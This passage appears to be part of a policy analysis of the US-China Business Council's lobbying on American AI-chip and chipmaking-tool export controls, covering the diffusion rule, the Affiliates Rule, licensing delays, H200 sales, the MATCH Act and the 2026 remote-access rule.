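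The controls have quite possibly both helped Naura and slowed Huawei. The council gave good reasons to think that Chinese toolmakers gained customers, but it did not show that China would be further behind in AI if American companies had kept selling. Its own concession about the 1960s makes that harder to argue. Jessica Brandt said at the same briefing that Beijing had chosen self-reliance for strategic reasons, and that neither selling nor renting chips to China would stop it. If she is right, lifting the controls would give American companies some more years of sales and China better machines and chips during those years.

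### The AI diffusion rule, the Stanford speech and the H20

The council objected more strongly to the AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued on January 13, 2025. The rule would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, sorted countries into three groups, and capped the computing power that many of them could buy. It would also have controlled the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, of some closed AI models. In its February paper, the council asked the administration to nullify the rule, arguing that caps on friendly countries would send buyers to other suppliers, most of them Chinese.

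That danger depends on how many good chips Chinese companies can export. If Huawei cannot supply its home market, it cannot quickly replace Nvidia in dozens of other countries, though it might over several years. The AI company Anthropic took the opposite view in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29, and urged the administration to keep and strengthen the rule, mainly to curb smuggling and limit China's access to computing power.

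The administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule only on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The council got most of what it had asked for, but so did the many other companies and allied governments that had protested.

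In a speech at Stanford on May 14, 2025, Stein said that US officials underestimated how much pain China could bear and inflict because its retaliation in Trump's first term had done little damage. He said they also overestimated their own leverage. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *The High Cost of Miscalculation* (2025) shows that he was talking mainly about tariffs, on which the administration had just retreated.

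On AI, Stein said that "a good enough model is a good enough model" and that China was "racing ahead" in putting AI to use. This is a reason to worry less about who has the best model, but chips still matter because offering AI to millions of customers takes a great many of them. Brandt expected that more American chips would help China apply AI as well as develop it.

The council seems to have made no public statement about the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed for China. The administration began requiring a license for it in April 2025 and reversed course that July. Doshi said China had not asked for the reversal. The council's general position would favor selling the H20 to China, at least where Chinese companies could already supply comparable chips.

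### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50 percent rule, which took effect immediately. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains that under the new rule, a foreign company faced the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held 50 percent or more of it. The rule also applied to companies owned by parties on BIS's separate Military End-User List and by some parties under Treasury sanctions.

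Exporters had to add up the stakes of all listed owners, even unrelated ones. The examples below follow the council's, except that the last one assumes company B is not itself on a list.

| Owners of the customer | Listed share | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated listed companies, 30% each | 60% | Yes |
| One listed company with 49% and control of operations | 49% | No |
| Listed company A with 30%; unlisted company B with 25%, itself half-owned by listed company C | 42.5% or 55% | Depends on the method |

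In the last case, an exporter who multiplies the stakes counts only half of B's 25 percent, for a total of 42.5 percent. Under the Treasury Department's method for sanctions, B counts as restricted because a listed company owns half of it, so the exporter adds B's whole stake and gets 55 percent. The US-China Business Council (2025) multiplied the stakes in its comment on the rule, but suggested that BIS adopt something like the Treasury method to make the calculation clear.

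The rule had strong support in Congress. The day after BIS issued it, John Moolenaar, who chaired the House Select Committee on China, said it would stop Chinese companies from hiding behind foreign front companies. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said his committee was working to write it into law, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs President Trump's Subsidiaries Export Controls Policy* (2025).

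AI chips already needed a license for any buyer in China, but the Affiliates Rule also covered ordinary goods that appear on no control list. Many more of the council's members sell medical products or consumer goods than AI chips. The council said the rule newly covered more than 20,000 Chinese entities. It also said that companies had stopped shipping supplies to civilian hospitals with military designations because they could not establish who owned the hospitals.

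The council asked BIS to suspend the rule for 120 days, backdated to September 29, and then to narrow it. It wanted a safe harbor, meaning protection from penalties for an exporter that had done four things:

- obtained official company records for the customer and its known parents
- bought an ownership report from a reputable data provider
- received a sworn statement from the customer that listed parties did not own half of it
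- found no evidence to the contrary

The exporter could then rely on the result for 365 days. These are sensible checks for an honest exporter, and they would give BIS a written record. But a front company would also sign the statement, and its owners could change within the year.

The council also argued that BIS could "swiftly list" a subsidiary created to evade controls. Huawei's history suggests otherwise, since BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 and, as Crosignani and colleagues note, kept adding its affiliates until April 2022. A rule based on ownership avoids that delay by covering a new subsidiary from its first day.

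The 49 percent example exposed a gap in the rule. To close it, the council suggested covering companies that a listed party controls through board seats or shareholder agreements, whatever its stake, which would have made the rule tougher in one respect. But the council's main complaint was that exporters could not trace shares, and they would find such agreements even harder to trace.

### Lobbying or rare earths?

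The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group whose board includes Oracle, Amazon and Exxon Mobil, also lobbied against the rule, writing to Trump in October to ask him to suspend it immediately. The group said the rule had halted billions of dollars of exports, according to Alper's Reuters report, *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025). BIS took comments until October 29, according to WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025).

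The next day, Trump met Xi in South Korea and the administration announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. Stein called the decision "especially welcome news" in the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Statement on Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025). The suspension took effect on November 10, after the rule had been in force for six weeks.

China's controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronics, explain the pause in the Affiliates Rule better than the council's lobbying does. Beijing announced sweeping restrictions on October 9, ten days after BIS issued the rule, and suspended them as part of the same deal. Mondaq's *BIS Plans to Halt Enforcement of the Recently Issued Affiliates Rule* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the two steps as an exchange. The pause was for a year, longer than the 120 days the council had requested.

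Lobbying may still have helped persuade Washington to give up this rule rather than another. American exporters had told the administration how much they disliked it, so suspending it would please them as well as Beijing. The council had also argued in its comment that the rule was endangering the trade talks, which made China's retaliation part of its case against the rule. But no public evidence shows that the business groups' letters and comments changed the decision. Doshi, who blamed lobbying for the later decision to sell H200 chips to China, attributed the administration's softer approach that autumn to its alarm over rare earths.

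The suspension has continued to follow the trade talks. It was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to January 10, 2027. On the same day, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, citing the latest round of talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS said in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that it had not considered the public comments on the Affiliates Rule when extending the suspension and would take them up in later rulemaking. As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended, and it will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again.

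## License delays, member surveys and new chip rules in 2026

In 2026 the council added a more practical complaint, that BIS was taking too long to decide on licenses. It cited its annual member survey and a much smaller survey about licensing. That year the US government made it easier to sell some AI chips to China and harder to rent them to Chinese companies.

### The annual surveys

The US-China Business Council (2026) received 175 responses to its 2026 member survey. Around 40 percent of companies reported negative effects from US export controls, such as lost sales, broken relationships with customers and a reputation in China as unreliable suppliers. Tariffs affected 72 percent of companies.

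The share of surveyed companies harmed by export controls was about the same in 2026 as in 2025. AFP's *American firms flag hit from US export controls targeting China* (2025) also gives a figure of about 40 percent, from a survey of 130 member firms between March and May 2025. That is roughly 52 companies in 2025 and 70 in 2026, but the increase may only mean that more companies answered. The council said in 2025 that the share had risen, and took this as a sign that the controls were affecting companies outside the chip industry.

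Earlier results are harder to compare because in 2022 and 2023 the council asked about sales lost to trade tensions in general. A company could have lost those sales because of tariffs or a Chinese customer's worries about future sanctions, so the answers do not measure the effect of export controls.

Seth (2026) reported in *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds* that export controls and sanctions together had affected nearly half of the survey respondents. About 61 percent of those affected had lost sales to Chinese competitors, five percentage points more than in 2025. If "nearly half" means about 85 companies, five points is about four companies, and a change in who answered could easily explain the increase.

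Members choose whether to answer the survey, and those with a grievance have more reason to do so. The results are also biased in the other direction, because companies that have given up on the Chinese market have little reason to remain members, and the survey would miss their losses.

When the council released the survey on June 10, Stein used the results to argue for improving controls rather than abolishing them. He said that controls needed to be strategic, calibrated and "fluid enough to adapt to global changes in technology," a position close to the sliding scale the council had been requesting since January 2024.

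### The flash survey on licensing

In July 2026 the council ran a flash survey of companies' experience with export licenses. The survey had 31 respondents, mostly from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare companies, Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. Long reviews were the most common complaint, cited by 95 percent. Two-thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had licenses pending for one to two years.

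Companies also had trouble finding out what BIS wanted. Some could not reach licensing officers by phone. Half complained that BIS's technical advisory committees, which had let companies comment on regulations and learn about upcoming changes, were no longer meeting. BIS has reportedly cut most of its contact with these committees since 2025. Another complaint, raised by 38 percent, was the growing use of "is informed" letters, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a license. Nvidia and AMD received such letters in 2022.

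The council emphasized lost business most. It reported that 82 percent of companies had pending licenses for items with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. Because of license delays, 73 percent of companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55 percent to other foreign competitors.

These percentages probably describe very few companies. The charts show only 20 or 21 answers, and the figures on lost business all fit a group of 11. For example:

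- 8 ÷ 11 = 72.7 percent, which rounds to the 73 percent that lost sales to Chinese competitors

So "73 percent" probably means eight of the 11 companies. The survey seems to give no separate count for these questions, but the 82 and 55 percent figures also match whole numbers of companies out of 11. One company's answer could change a result by nine percentage points. Even if the council had chosen the 11 at random, the true share among similar companies could plausibly be from about 40 to 90 percent.

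In the survey, 36 percent of companies, probably four, reported losing at least tens of millions of dollars because of delays. Some of them reported losses of hundreds of millions or even billions. The council's claim that delays were costing the United States "billions in exports" therefore relies on estimates from a handful of unnamed companies. It may still be true, because a few large orders can account for much of a toolmaker's sales.

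The survey is good evidence that some companies have waited a very long time for licenses and lost customers as a result, but poor evidence of how common this is, even among the council's members. The companies also judged for themselves whether foreign products were comparable to their own. A company waiting for a license has an interest in saying they are, because that makes refusing the license look pointless. BIS could check the claim by comparing the products, as the council proposed in 2025.

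The survey does not show whether the delays held back the Chinese buyers. Most of the companies that answered probably do not sell AI chips, so their experience is better evidence about licensing in general than about the controls on those chips.

Of the companies that answered a survey question about the Affiliates Rule, 85 percent expected a moderate or severe impact if the rule returned. Twenty-seven percent, probably three of the 11, linked license delays to Chinese retaliation in their industry, including over rare earths.

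### How long does a license take?

BIS's own figures, which do not depend on which companies chose to answer a survey, support the complaint about delays. According to Zheng, BIS's annual reports to Congress show that the average processing time rose about 63 percent, from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. BIS also processed nearly 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, so a larger number of completed applications does not explain the slowdown.

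These figures appear to cover exports to all countries, so they do not show how long licenses for China take. Some companies could also wait much longer than the 62-day average. If BIS counts only applications it has finished, an application pending for two years does not affect the average until BIS decides on it.

The council said that waits of more than three months exceeded a "statutory" limit of 90 days. The limit actually comes from an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995 and from BIS's regulations. Agencies must resolve an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days of its registration, but some delays do not count toward the limit, including certain checks on a buyer abroad. An application pending for four months may therefore still be within the rules, though these exceptions seem unlikely to explain many waits of a year or two.

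Delays hurt exporters even when BIS would have refused the license, because a refusal lets a company appeal, change the product or look for another customer. The council has a strong case for faster decisions, whatever one thinks of the controls, but more staff would solve the delays without BIS removing anything from the control list.

### Stein's statements on AI and national security

Stein spoke about AI in March 2026 at the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily paraphrased him as saying that the priority in developing AI should be to improve people's livelihoods "rather than simply winning the race" (Meng, Xu-Pan and Wang, 2026, *Sean Stein breaks down China-US business & tech questions*). The article does not quote him directly on this or connect the point to chips.

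He said nothing about export controls in his statement on the May summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing. In the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Notes Progress from Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), he welcomed a "renewed commitment to stability" and asked for further tariff cuts. This emphasis was natural because the council's members had reported much more trouble from tariffs than from export controls.

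Stein came closer to addressing the chip dispute in September, in an interview with China Media Group, the state broadcaster. *Stabile Beziehungen zwischen China und den USA schaffen weltweit Klarheit* (Ren, 2026), a German-language report on a Chinese state website, quotes him comparing national security and relations with China to two circles that had once overlapped slightly and now overlapped almost completely, so that even tourism and education had become security questions. He said the council tells both governments to define national security very narrowly and transparently.

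Chinese state media had an obvious reason to publish this criticism of Washington, but it matches what the council has told BIS for years. Stein did not address the hardest question, which is whether a narrow definition should include the chips used to train the most powerful AI models. Even people who want a narrow definition may include them. In another September interview, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *USCBC president says maintaining strong U.S.-China economic ties is "absolutely essential"* (Xiong, 2026), he talked about trade and Chinese innovation but not export controls.

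### Selling the H200 to China

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain AI chips to China. This opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, the chip that McGuire had compared with Huawei's.

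The text in the Federal Register sets several conditions. Sales to China must not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

The conditions partly address Doshi's objection that Nvidia's chips for China come from the same factories as its chips for Americans, but not the worry that the H200 would help China develop AI. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House China committee in April that selling China cutting-edge chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).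 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that American companies could push back against Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad.

The council's position on H200 sales is unclear. Its interest in faster licensing is still relevant to them, because case-by-case review helps a seller only if BIS eventually decides the case.

### The MATCH Act

Meanwhile, Congress was considering a bill that would make allies copy American controls on chipmaking tools. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) announced the Senate version of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on April 2. The bill had sponsors from both parties, including the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes it as Congress's attempt to act after the administration had been reluctant to update the controls.

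The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast. If they did not, the United States would restrict their companies' tools under the foreign direct product rule. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) names Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, and the toolmakers Naura and AMEC, among others, in its findings about gaps in the current controls. Supporters also worry that a Chinese company can get equipment for an older factory and later move it to a more advanced one. The council faced a similar problem in 2023, when it asked BIS to let suppliers keep serving older production lines in mixed factories.

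Supporters of the bill start from the same facts the council used in its backfill argument. The Vandenberg Coalition endorses the bill, and its *STATEMENT* objects that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools in China that American companies cannot. The council had used this difference to argue for both looser American rules and closer coordination. The bill's sponsors want to remove the difference by getting the allies to tighten their rules, which would protect American toolmakers from those competitors without giving Chinese factories more machines.

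The allies have a lot of money at stake. The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing* reported that ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, down from 33 percent the year before. The American company Lam Research got 43 percent of its revenue from China in the first quarter and expected that to fall below 30 percent. The existing controls had left much of the trade in tools alone.

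The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in April, and China's commerce ministry said it would take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to MLex (2026). The proposal to make allies match American tool controls had not become law as of mid-November.

The council's position on the MATCH Act is also unclear, and its past requests suggest reasons both to support and to oppose the bill. It wanted controls to cover only items that allies also control, which the bill might bring about. But it had opposed using the foreign direct product rule to control machines with only one American chip, and it wanted Washington to persuade its allies before acting.

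### Renting chips in other countries

The last big change of the year concerned remote access, which the January rule had addressed only for chips sold to China. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

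The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on November 16, 2026, that largely ended this freedom for big Chinese customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that it will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. BIS will review applications case by case.

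Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance." To rate a chip, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the calculation is:

- 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 for one H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s at the threshold

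TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the equivalent for the newer B200 at about 330 chips. AI companies train their largest models on many thousands of chips, so a Chinese company could not rent enough from one center without exceeding the limit. The limit also applies to data centers linked to work as a single system. A company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected centers, but these would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one, which requires fast connections between chips.

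The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online store, but not systems that generate text, images, video or code.

Separately, sellers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. BIS said these countries posed a higher-than-normal risk that someone would divert the chips. It made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there, if the seller meets reporting requirements.

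The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities were investigating whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

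The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts its own rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule and directed BIS to issue it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule. If he is right, business groups that wanted a milder rule could not rely on persuading BIS. The council also has contacts at Treasury and the White House, but there is no public evidence that it used them here.

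Supporters mainly argued that it made little sense to stop China from buying chips while letting it rent them. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar praised the rule for closing loopholes "China has been exploiting for years." The House had already passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to bring remote access under export controls. BIS warned that rented chips could train AI models for cyberattacks and weapons development. These risks do not depend on where the chips are, although a data center outside China can cut off a customer who rents chips, which is impossible once the customer owns them.

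In 2024, the council had asked BIS to consider comments before imposing any cloud control and to cover only a narrow set of entities with identifiable security risks. BIS instead put the rule into force on November 19, three days after releasing it, and covered every company headquartered in China that rents enough computing power. The threshold and the exemption for recommender systems spare some ordinary customers, but data centers and chip sellers now have to trace who owns their customers, which the council had already called unworkable under the Affiliates Rule.

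The council's view of the finished rule is unclear. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until about February 17 to get a license, so the speed of BIS's reviews will matter to them too.
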